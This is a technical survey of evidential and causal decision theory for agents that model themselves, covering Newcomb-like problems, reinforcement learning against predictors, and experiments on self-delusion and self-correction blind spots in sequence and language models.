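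The best-known objection to evidential decision theory uses a different example, in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Suppose that 10% of people have the parasite, and that 90% of those people would pet the kitten, as would 30% of the others. Petting the kitten has a value of 1 and having the parasite has a value of −50. Petting raises the probability of the parasite to 25%, and not petting lowers it to 1.6%. The evidential agent uses these probabilities, so it expects −11.5 from petting and −0.8 from not petting, and leaves the kitten alone. The causal agent uses 10% for both actions, so it expects −4 from petting and −5 from not petting, and pets the kitten. The causal agent seems right, since petting the kitten has no effect on whether the agent has the parasite.

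Defenders of evidential decision theory answer with the "tickle defence". The parasite influences the choice through a fondness for cats, which the agent can notice before it decides. Once the agent has taken that feeling into account, petting a cat gives no further evidence of the parasite. The robot with the unrecorded heat reflex couldn't take its reflex into account in this way. The defence is much less effective against Newcomb's problem, because the link there runs through the decision procedure itself, and the agent may have no separate feeling to notice first.

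### Contracts, peeking and doctors

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to sequences of decisions and find further problems with each. In one variation of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay \$300,000 for a contract that obliges it to pay another \$2,000 if it two-boxes. A causal agent buys the contract if the offer comes before the prediction, because it will one-box with the contract and can expect \$690,000, compared with \$11,000 without it. An evidential agent one-boxes without the contract and keeps the \$300,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory with thought experiments in which causal agents choose inconsistently over time.

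Evidential agents have a similar problem with information. An evidential agent offered a free look into the opaque box before choosing would refuse, because it would take both boxes once it saw the contents, and being an agent that takes both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty. A causal agent is indifferent between looking and not looking.

Evidential decision theory also has two versions in sequential problems, because the agent can condition on its next action or on its whole future policy. Everitt and colleagues show the difference with a version of the parasite problem in which the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions only on its next action goes to the doctor. An agent that conditions on its policy treats the fact that it would refuse to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The causal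 agent goes to the doctor and pets the kitten. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer.

The sequential causal agent of Everitt and colleagues also differs from the Bayesian control rule. It treats the action it is considering as an intervention but counts its past actions as evidence about the hidden state. In the earlier example with two levers, if this agent used the specialists' probabilities as a model of itself, it would weight the two modes evenly when valuing its first pull. Right after the pull, it would make the naive mixture agent's mistake of treating its own action as evidence about the mode. In Everitt and colleagues' setting this inference is valid, because they assume that the model correctly describes how the hidden state influences the agent.

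Everitt and colleagues also find that the causal agent's behaviour depends on how the designer models the hidden state, even when the probabilities of actions and outcomes stay the same. A designer can describe the same environment with several hidden states, or with a single hidden state and more randomness. The evidential agents behave the same way under both descriptions, but the causal agent changes, and under the second it acts like the agent that conditions on its next action. They know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. The example of the prize and the frog raised a similar problem.

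### Learning to take one box

If the agent plays repeatedly, it can learn from what it finds in the box. For example, an agent that follows the control rule might have two operation modes. In the first, the hypothesis is that the contents match the agent's choice 99% of the time, and the policy is to one-box. In the second, the hypothesis is that the box is full half the time whatever the agent does, and the policy is to two-box. Both modes start with weight 1/2.

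If the agent takes one box and finds the million, the odds on the first hypothesis rise to 1.98 to 1, because this outcome has probability 0.99 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. If the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, the odds change by the same factor. Ten correct predictions in a row bring them to about 926 to 1. A wrong prediction divides the odds by 50, but happens only once in a hundred rounds. The agent soon takes one box almost every time, although it has treated each of its actions as an intervention and learned only from the boxes' contents.

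This works because the designer included a hypothesis in which the choice affects what is in the box. The hypothesis is causally false, since the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses, but its predictions are correct. If the designer had included only hypotheses with the true causal order, in which the choice makes no difference to the contents, the agent would two-box every time. It would learn correctly that the box is nearly always empty, and would earn \$11,000 a round on average instead of \$990,000.

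Repeated play doesn't settle the original dispute. A defender of two-boxing can say that the first agent reasoned wrongly and got lucky. And if the predictor learns from past rounds, even a causal agent has a good reason to one-box, because its current choice affects later predictions.

### When the predictor reads the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out that the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor has a fixed accuracy that the agent can't lower by randomizing. They instead study a predictor that knows the agent's action probabilities, which they consider more realistic for AI systems. An AI system can at least act pseudo-randomly, but someone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

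In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent one contains 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the box is full with probability $p$. One-boxing then pays $10p$ on average and two-boxing pays $10p+5$, so the agent's average reward is

$$p\times 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p.$$

The best policy is to one-box every time, for a reward of 10. But a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each action will find that two-boxing yields 5 more at every value of $p$. The only policy it can settle on is two-boxing, for a reward of 5.

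Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider learners that estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates become accurate, such a learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. The estimates of standard methods such as Q-learning become accurate if the learner tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. A learner that stops exploring can also settle on other policies. For example, it can settle on one-boxing because it no longer finds out what taking both boxes would pay.

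In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will go to and waits there. The agent's best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. But an epsilon-greedy learner always favours one action, so it can't converge to this policy, and it never settles on any other. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which no softmax learner, another common type, can converge.

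Their practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers don't know which day it is. Careful driving may then give better results. But once everyone knows that the cars are always careful, people cut them off more often, and some of the benefit disappears. The experiment didn't measure this loss because it only tested careful driving on days when other drivers didn't know to expect it.

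A learner can avoid this by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among the policies they consider. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalizes their setting to environments that run a copy of the agent to determine what it would do in other circumstances, where one-boxing is again optimal. Ortega and Braun's formula for ordinary decision theory, which picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest $\mathbf{E}[U\mid\pi]$, also leads to one-boxing if the designer lets the box's contents depend on the policy.

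The control rule gives a less clear result against this kind of predictor. With the two modes from the previous example, the agent one-boxes with probability $w$, the first mode's weight, so the contents match its choice with probability $w^2+(1-w)^2$. At $w=1/2$ they match half the time, and a match followed by a mismatch cuts the odds on the first mode to 4% of what they were. At $w=0.95$ they match 90.5% of the time, and the odds grow by an average factor of 1.28 per round. One-boxing therefore sustains itself once the agent almost always chooses it, but an undecided agent tends to move away from it.

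Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-Directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-Like Problems*, studies an agent that maximizes the score an overseer gives it. If the overseer scores actions by their expected utility, two decision theories are involved, the one the agent uses to choose and the one the overseer uses to score. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an overseer who calculates expected utility causally and hasn't seen inside the box will always score two-boxing higher than one-boxing.

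### Two agents that learn about each other

The environment can also be another learner. In 2013, Ortega and Braun coupled two Thompson-sampling agents so that each was the other's environment. The agents played matching pennies, in which each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, both players choose heads half the time.

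Each agent assumed that the other played heads with a fixed probability, and its hypotheses were the possible values of that probability. It started from a uniform prior, and on each turn it drew a value from its posterior and played the best response to that value. Player 1 played heads if the value was above 1/2. The assumption was false, because each agent was adapting to the other. In the simulation, the average of each agent's posterior still approached 1/2, and Ortega and Braun concluded that the agents converge to the Nash equilibrium.

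An average close to 1/2 is weaker evidence of equilibrium than it seems, because the agents can still be far from an even mixture on any given turn. Suppose player 1 has seen 5,050 heads in 10,000 turns, which is a typical deviation for a fair coin. Its estimate is then 0.505 with a standard deviation of 0.005. About 84% of its draws are above 1/2, so it plays heads on that turn with a probability of about 84%.

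Ortega and Braun also sketch a proof. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the hypothesis that matches the opponent's equilibrium behaviour, and let $D$ be the relative entropy of the agent's prediction from that behaviour. They show that one more observation changes $D$, on average, by at most

$$-2D-\ln w.$$

They argue that this bound is negative when $w$ is close to one, because $-\ln w$ is then close to zero. But $D$ also goes to zero. In matching pennies, $2D$ can never exceed $-\ln\bigl(w(2-w)\bigr)$, so the bound is always at least $\ln(2-w)$, which is positive for every $w$ below one. At $w=0.9$, it still allows $D$ to grow by 0.095. With the uniform prior in the simulation, the exact value 1/2 has zero weight, so the bound is infinite. The claim for this game therefore rests on the simulation.

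Treating actions as interventions is justified here because each agent uses its own random numbers, so its choice gives no evidence about the other's choice on the same turn beyond what the history already shows. The same construction does badly in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to every fixed probability of cooperation, so every mode defects and both agents get 1 every turn, although exact copies could each have got 3 by cooperating.

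### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that takes account of copies needs some model of its own behaviour. The theoretical work on this starts from AIXI, an idealized agent due to Marcus Hutter. AIXI is Bayes-optimal over all computable environments, with more prior weight on the simpler ones, and it has no beliefs about its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues describe a variant called Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps one mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies it might be running. After a history $h$, it chooses

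$$\arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a),$$

the action with the highest value if the agent behaves afterwards as $\zeta$ predicts. This replaces AIXI's search through all future plans with a single step of improvement.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One assumption, known as a *grain of truth*, is that the mixture $\zeta$ includes the agent's actual policy. This is hard to satisfy because the policy depends on $\zeta$, so adding the policy to the mixture changes the policy. Catt and colleagues didn't show that their mixture satisfies this assumption. Meulemans and colleagues, and separately Wyeth and colleagues, later did so for mixtures built with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

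Self-AIXI has a model of itself, but its action still tells it nothing about its environment, because the two mixtures are separate. Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* has hypotheses about whole universes, and each universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for what it observes. When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, the weight of each universe changes to

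$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},$$

where $\rho$ is the mixture of all the universes. This is the naive mixture agent's update, except that the universes are supposed to describe the agent's own behaviour instead of the specialists'. If one of them does so correctly, conditioning on the action is sound. The embedded agent also plans for the highest expected reward instead of drawing actions from the mixture.

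In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the agent believes with probability $c$ that the other player is a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects cooperation half the time. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $3c+1.5(1-c)$, and defecting has one of $c+3(1-c)$. The agent cooperates if $c$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. A causal agent with the same beliefs defects, because it doesn't let its own choice change what it expects the other player to do.

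Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Kalai and Lehrer had shown that ordinary Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. A Nash equilibrium rules out cooperation in a single round of the twin prisoner's dilemma, but a subjective embedded equilibrium can support it.

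They also argue that an agent has a general reason to expect others to resemble it. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same program can describe both. An agent that gives simpler universes more prior weight will therefore find its own policy informative about its environment. They prove that this information is always positive, but it can be very small, and the example needs a probability of 43%.

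They choose evidential over causal decision theory partly for practical reasons. One is its results, since evidential reasoning opens up new ways to cooperate. The other is convenience, since current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason resolves the example of the parasite. They describe the causal alternative as updating beliefs about the universe on observations alone, as the Bayesian control rule does.

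The grain of truth remains a strong assumption. In concurrent work, Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent that predicts its actions and observations with a single standard mixture, without a reflective construction. They found that the agent's own behaviour falls outside its set of hypotheses, and that it fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with reflective oracles and with a new construction that they prove exists.

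Even with a grain of truth, the theorem doesn't imply that the agents will cooperate. It guarantees accurate predictions along the history that actually occurs, but the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may stay wrong. An agent that initially doubts that the other player is a copy will defect and see the other player defect too, and it may never test what happens if it cooperates.

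## Self-delusion in learned sequence models

Engineers now build agents that work much like the naive mixture agent. They train a *sequence model*, such as the neural network behind a chatbot, to predict the next symbol in recordings of people, for example driving cars, guiding robot arms or answering questions. They then have the model act by carrying out its predictions. The model learns from the recordings how the demonstrators usually behaved, so nobody lists the operation modes. But the demonstrators often acted on information that the recordings don't show. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model trained this way will delude itself when it acts, because it treats its own past actions as if a demonstrator had chosen them.

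### An imitator with five levers

One example is a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert knows which lever is best, but pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator has an exact model of the expert and the machine, but doesn't know which lever is best, so it gives each lever probability 1/5 of being the best. On each turn, it draws its action from the model's prediction of what the expert would do next.

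Suppose the imitator pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 when it is the best lever as when it isn't, and a loss on lever 3 is a third as likely when it is the best. An imitator that conditions on its own pull multiplies these two factors, which doubles the odds on lever 3 against every other lever. Its belief that lever 3 is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 despite the loss. If the imitator treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the belief falls to 1/13.

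Ortega and colleagues give three runs of twenty pulls for each method. Lever 1 is the best in all of them.

| Treatment of past actions | Levers pulled, in order |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | 34333 33333 33333 33333 |
| Conditioning | 21212 11111 11111 11111 |
| Conditioning | 55222 25241 22222 22225 |
| Intervening | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| Intervening | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| Intervening | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

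With conditioning, the imitator settled on lever 3 in one run, lever 1 in another and mostly lever 2 in the last. With interventions, it tried more levers early on and ended on lever 1 every time.

The printed runs don't fit the stated probabilities well. The imitator's prediction is an average over experts who each choose their favourite lever with probability 0.6, so it never exceeds 0.6 for any lever. The top row shows 18 consecutive pulls of lever 3, which would have a probability of at most about one in ten thousand. The runs probably come from an expert who chooses the favourite lever with a probability higher than the stated 0.6.

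But the argument also holds for the stated expert. Suppose lever 1 is the best and the imitator is nearly sure that lever 3 is. If the imitator conditions on its own pulls, its odds on lever 3 against lever 1 grow by a geometric mean factor of about 1.7 per pull, whereas if it treats them as interventions, the odds shrink by a factor of about 1.5.

### A model that reads its own words

A language model's actions and observations are both words (strictly, "tokens", which can also be parts of words). Ortega and colleagues consider an exchange in which a user supplies the first and third words, the model supplies the second, and the model must now predict the fourth. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the people who wrote the training text knew or intended but didn't write down. Ordinary prediction weights the possible values of $\theta$ by

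$$P(\theta\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2).$$

The model chose $x_2$ without knowing $\theta$, so the factor $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$ should drop out, as it did for the statistician's simulated coin toss. But a language model learns only the final prediction $P(x_4\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)$, so it contains no separate factor that an engineer could delete.

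*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar example. Suppose someone asks a model about a research paper, and the model guesses that the author is "Maxwell", a name to which it assigned a probability of 5%. People who name a paper's author have usually seen the name, so suppose also that they are right 95% of the time when they write "Maxwell". After writing the name, a model that conditions on its own text assigns a probability of 95% to Maxwell being the author, and it continues the text on that basis.

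Ortega and colleagues also imagine a fast-food AI that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. This invented conversation illustrates the theory but isn't evidence for it. They warn that the same error can enter through training if a model's output ends up in the web text used to retrain it, because that text will confirm the model's existing biases.

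### Asking for a good result

Some designers want a sequence model to produce better than typical behaviour. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns from games labelled with their total reward, or *return*. It then chooses actions by predicting what a player would do in a game with a high return.

Ortega and colleagues object that choosing a goal is itself an action. In the recordings, a high return is partly evidence of favourable circumstances, but choosing a high return as the goal doesn't change the agent's circumstances.

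The earlier example with a safe lever and a doubtful one shows the harm. The safe lever pays with probability 0.6, and the doubtful lever is equally likely to pay always or never. Suppose the recordings come from experts who know the doubtful lever and pull it only when it pays. Half of the recorded experts therefore pull it and always win. The other half pull the safe lever and win 60% of the time, so 62.5% of the winners pulled the doubtful lever.

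An agent that has no information about the doubtful lever and imitates all the players wins 55% of the time. If it is conditioned on winning, and so imitates the winners, it wins only 53.75% of the time, because it now pulls the doubtful lever more often than the safe one. Always pulling the safe lever would win 60% of the time.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a network so that it treats its own actions as interventions. It requires an expert who knows the hidden variable and is available throughout training. Each training run goes as follows:

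1. The trainer draws a task at random and reveals its hidden variable to the expert but not to the learner.
2. The learner predicts the expert's next action, draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out.
3. The expert states what it would have done after the same history. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to *that* action.
4. The environment responds to the learner's action. The learner's loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response.

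Training on the actual response is called *factual teaching*. Training on the expert's answer is called *counterfactual teaching* because nobody carries out the action the expert names, and the history continues from the learner's action. The training algorithm also has to treat that action as fixed when it adjusts the network, so that the learner isn't rewarded for choosing actions that make later predictions easier.

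The method works because the learner chooses its actions without seeing the hidden variable, so its action probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, as in the earlier argument for interventions. Among training runs with the same history, the tasks therefore occur in the proportions given by the intervention formula. The loss is lowest when the learner predicts the expert's average answer over those tasks, which is the Bayesian control rule. Random actions would also work if the expert still gave the action it would take after each history.

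Among training runs on the five-lever machine that began with the learner pulling lever 3 and losing, lever 3 is the best lever in one out of 13. The expert would therefore pull it next in about 14% of these runs, and the learner learns to pull it with that probability. In recordings of the expert's own play, lever 3 is the best in a third of the games that begin the same way, and the expert pulls it again in 27% of them. A network trained on those recordings learns the 27% probability, which correctly predicts the expert's next pull but is the wrong probability for the network to use when it acts.

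Language makes this training harder to arrange because either party might produce any word. Ortega and colleagues suggest giving each word a second symbol for when it is an intervention, but the network then has to learn about the two symbols separately. The added symbols increase the number of possible histories of three binary symbols from 8 to 64.

The procedure resembles DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm in which an expert also labels the situations that the learner has reached. But DAgger teaches the learner to recover when its small mistakes lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover, such as a car drifting onto the verge. The better the learner predicts the expert, the less it needs this help. When the expert acts on a hidden variable, however, self-delusion occurs even if the learner predicts the expert perfectly, so a larger network or more recordings won't prevent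 it.

### What recordings leave out

Recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose a recorded expert pulled lever 2 first and the learner pulls lever 4. The recording doesn't show how the machine would have responded to lever 4 or what the expert would have done next. Switching to another recording that begins with lever 4 doesn't help, because the expert's choice of lever 4 makes it more likely that the recording comes from a machine with a different best lever.

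More data doesn't remove the difficulty, because two different causal orders can produce identical records, as in the prize-or-frog problem. An agent therefore can't learn from records alone whether its choice affects where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the designer has to supply assumptions about the hidden variable, and in 2021 they described how to build these into the training as an open problem.

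They also describe conditions under which the error is small. It disappears if the recordings include everything the expert acted on, and it is minor if the observations quickly reveal the rest. For example, if the best of the five levers paid with probability 0.99 and the others with probability 0.01, a loss would divide the odds on a lever by 99 while the pull multiplied them by only six, so even the deluded imitator would abandon a bad lever after one pull. Similarly, the error should be small for a language model when the user has stated clearly what they want, and larger when the model writes at length from a vague request.

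### Retraining on what really happened

Douglas and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no expert. The designer lets the model act, records the real outcomes and trains the model on these records. The actions in this data don't depend on the hidden variable, so ordinary prediction gives the correct effect of each action. The hidden variable can remain unobserved, but it must vary from one trial to the next as it will when the model is in use.

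A 2024 experiment tested for self-delusion in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. The model had to open a padlock with 15 switches, flipping one per turn. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had new random settings each time. The experts in the training data knew the full code and never flipped a switch unnecessarily. The model could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the rest. It also learned that an expert's last flip opens the lock, so it expected its own guesses to work.

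Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the relative entropy, in nats, between the model's predicted probability that the lock would open and the true probability.

| Training | Delusion | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

The value 1.3863 is the logarithm of 4, which the measure gives when a model is certain of success but the real chance is one in four. Retraining reduced it by a factor of about eight. The experiment directly demonstrates self-delusion in a trained network, because the experimenters controlled what the experts knew and could calculate the correct belief. But retraining mostly corrected the model's predictions and barely improved its play. The low score for random play supports the practical point that a model can efficiently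 learn the structure of a task from experts and unlearn the delusion afterwards.

### Expecting to play badly

A model can also draw false conclusions about its own future behaviour. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence* and illustrate it with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

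Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who open with a diamond play two more and win, while half of those who open with a heart win. Two thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart. A model conditioned on winning imitates these winners, so it opens with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always play the other two diamonds and win if it opened with one. This happens because its opening probabilities depend on how the random players continued, rather than on how the model itself would continue.

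In self-delusion, the model treats its own action as evidence about a fact that the expert knew. Here nothing about the game is hidden, and the model instead treats its action as evidence about what kind of player will make the remaining moves.

Retraining helps here too. If the designer retrains the model on its own winning games, an opening diamond always leads to a win. The model's probability of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5, with the odds doubling each round. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite game with a single win-or-lose reward at the end, as long as the player sees the full state and the original data give every move some probability.

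Their experimental support is weaker. They trained a transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it for wins against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. Its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83, counting a draw as half a win. Incoherence, measured as the divergence between the model's behaviour when asked for a win and when not, fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues note that their theory predicts lower incoherence only in the limit. The experiment therefore shows that retraining improved play, but not that it did so by making the model more coherent.

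### Seeing one's own answer

Large language models are harder to test for self-delusion than the padlock player, because nobody knows what the people who wrote their training text knew. An experimenter can still check whether a model becomes more confident in an answer merely because it gave that answer.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing the answer with "xx". In some trials, they added advice that supposedly came from another model.

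Without advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was almost perfectly calibrated when that answer was hidden, but the model was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was visible. Across all advice conditions, it changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

Several controls rule out simple explanations. To test for copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers is even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with a wrong one. The model changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of trials when it was wrong, and in 8.8% when it was the model's own correct answer. The effect also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt.

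In the most informative control, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect vanished: the model changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An ideal reasoner would do the opposite, because another model's answer is at least weak evidence about the latitude, while the reasoner's own answer adds nothing to the beliefs that produced it.

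This is close to what Ortega and colleagues predicted. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence behind it, but they measured confidence as the probability that the model gave to repeating its answer. People rarely change their answers when nothing new has come up, so a model trained on their conversations may predict the same answer again without having become surer of the latitude. A better test would be to ask the model something that follows from the latitude, such as whether the city lies north of another one.

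*Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) reports a related effect in perception, called "previous-belief contamination". A speech model labels a speaker's emotion from moment to moment, and its last label becomes part of the next prompt. The experimenters changed that label while keeping the audio the same, to test whether it affected the model's judgement of the audio. They separate judging the current audio from revising the running estimate of the speaker's emotion. Because emotions persist, the previous label can be a good reason to revise the running estimate, but it shouldn't change a judgement about the current sound alone.

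### Errors that lead to more errors

In many other studies, models repeat or compound their mistakes, but repetition alone isn't evidence of self-delusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then checked its answer on the hundredth turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors couldn't carry over through the arithmetic.

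Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in the history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after a hundred correct turns but were less accurate when the history contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning", but the task contains no hidden fact for the model to be deluded about, since the dictionary and instructions are in the prompt. If the model infers anything from its errors, it may be that whoever wrote the text makes mistakes, which is closer to predictor-policy incoherence. The model may also just be continuing a pattern, as models do with any examples in a prompt. The experiment varied the number of errors but not their source, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

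A bad history doesn't always make a model's later replies worse. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with either their own earlier replies or the correct ones in the history. With short prompts, the two conditions were indistinguishable. With the most detailed prompt, replies based on the model's own history drifted away from the correct ones within ten turns and never recovered, while replies based on the correct history stayed steady for all 36 turns. Across all the prompts, one measure of overlap with the correct replies showed no significant difference between the conditions, but another was higher with the correct history for all nine models.

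*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that in conversations between several models, the text became increasingly predictable from what the models had already written. The effect was weaker when the researchers substituted a different conversation or shuffled the original one. This shows that a conversation's own history increasingly constrains it, but does not show whether the models came to believe what they had written.

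In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own reply. With a drop of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from about 28% of its own. Tsui calls this the "self-correction blind spot".

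Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data rather than to models believing whatever they have written. The datasets that developers use to train chatbots contain almost no examples of someone making an error and then correcting it, so models rarely correct themselves mid-reply. When he added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge they needed to correct the error.

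This doesn't exclude self-delusion, because people tend to write "Wait" when they have noticed a mistake, so the word is evidence to the model that the preceding sentence is wrong. The two conditions also differ in more than authorship, since a user's message calls for a reply, while a model that has finished its own answer can stop.

The blind spot seems to matter much less for natural errors than for planted ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have corrected those errors in their own output but didn't. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, whoever had made them.

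### Whether reinforcement learning helps

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own actions, so Douglas and colleagues expect it to reduce both self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence. But their padlock and tic-tac-toe players were small networks, and the researchers leave language models to future work.

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, stayed accurate on the hundredth turn even when every earlier answer was wrong. Part of this benefit may come from ignoring the past rather than interpreting it correctly. Thinking mode drops the reasoning from earlier turns, the new reasoning doesn't refer back to earlier answers, and removing the history helped ordinary models too. Asking ordinary models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

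Tsui also found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, but reinforcement learning was not needed to reduce it. When he trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary prediction on 5,306 written examples that included errors and corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites 2025 work that instead concluded that reinforcement learning rather than supervised training gives a model usable self-correction. The findings may be compatible, because Tsui's examples came from reasoning models, and his model could have copied a habit that reinforcement learning had produced in them.

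Kumaran and colleagues provide evidence against a complete cure for self-delusion. They found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, also stuck to its own answer more often when it could see that answer. They tested only 150 questions per condition, and they couldn't check whether the model's confidence also rose because they had no access to its probabilities.

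Slot-machine tasks come closest to the five-lever example. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 models tend to choose whichever action appears most often in their history, much as the deluded imitator does. For actions repeated up to ten times, reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning reduced the share of choices that went to the most frequent action from 70% to 35%, but didn't eliminate the bias.

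The same experiments suggest that the problem lies in how the models choose actions, not in false beliefs. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was, they chose the best-looking action among those already tried in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. Treating past actions as interventions wouldn't fix this failure to act on correct reasoning.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained language models on slot machines, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of an expert algorithm. The trained models performed about as well as Thompson sampling, including in games six times longer than those in training. But they were more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring early and get stuck on a bad lever.

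An agent that has become too greedy can produce the same record of play as one that treats its own pulls as evidence of which lever is best. To tell them apart, an experimenter could show a model the same pulls and payouts twice, once as its own choices and once as a stranger's random picks, and ask each time which lever is best. A model that is only greedy would give the same answer both times, while a self-deluded one would favour the levers presented as its own choices.
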